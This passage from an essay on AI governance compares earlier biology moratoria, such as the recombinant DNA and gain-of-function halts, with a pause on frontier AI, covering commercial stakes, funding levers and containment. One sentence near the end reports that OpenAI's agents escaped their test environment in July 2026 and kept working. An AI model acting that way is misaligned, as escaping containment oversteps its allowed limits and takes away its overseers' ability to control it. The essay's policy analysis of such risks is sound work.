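In the two cases where a halt led directly to detailed rules, the people who called for the halt could largely carry it out themselves. Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments, and the US government stopped its own funding. Both also said in advance who would write the rules to replace the halt. The 2019 call on genome editing was at least as precise as either of these, which suggests that clearly defining a halt is not enough to produce detailed rules.

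Four well-known cases are not enough to tell which of these features mattered. The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts shared several of them, and NIH was central to both, so the two cases are hardly independent. Halts that failed quickly are also less likely to be well known. The rules that follow a halt may change later. NIH spent years loosening its rules on recombinant DNA, while the US government went from reviewing dangerous gain-of-function work to refusing to fund it.

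### How frontier AI differs

The commercial stakes are much higher for AI than they were for recombinant DNA. When the scientists met at Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, and researchers mostly stood to lose time and perhaps credit for a discovery. AI companies already sell the models that a pause would affect, and they need the income to pay for the next ones. The biotechnology industry a few years after Asilomar might be a closer comparison. Congress never placed that industry under the NIH guidelines.

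Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could splice genes in 1975, so the number of actors is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Several of their leaders said in 2026 that they would slow down if the others did, which brings them closer to Berg's position than the laboratories were in 2023. But Berg's colleagues stopped first and then asked others to join them. The companies are also based in rival countries. Mertz's discovery is a warning that a small group of leaders can lose control of a technology when someone makes it easier to use.

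Public funding may be the most important difference between the earlier biology moratoria and a pause on AI. NIH did not need a new law to make universities follow its guidelines, because it could withhold their grants. Frontier AI companies rely mainly on investors and customers. A government can attach conditions to its own purchases of AI, but a company could give up those contracts and continue its work. Legislators would have to pass a statute to bind the company, and the gain-of-function policy acknowledges that the same is true for private laboratories.

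The idea of matching precautions to risk has already carried over to AI. Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the US biosafety levels, which resemble NIH's P1 to P4 containment levels. But biologists could add a second barrier by using bacteria that die outside the laboratory, and AI developers have no dependable equivalent. For example, OpenAI's agents kept working after they escaped their test environment in July 2026.

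NIH could also relax its rules because years of safe experiments were good evidence that similar experiments would be safe. A safe record with one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, which may be able to do things the earlier model could not. An AI regulator that started with strict rules, as the scientists at Asilomar recommended for their own field, might therefore have to wait much longer to loosen them safely.
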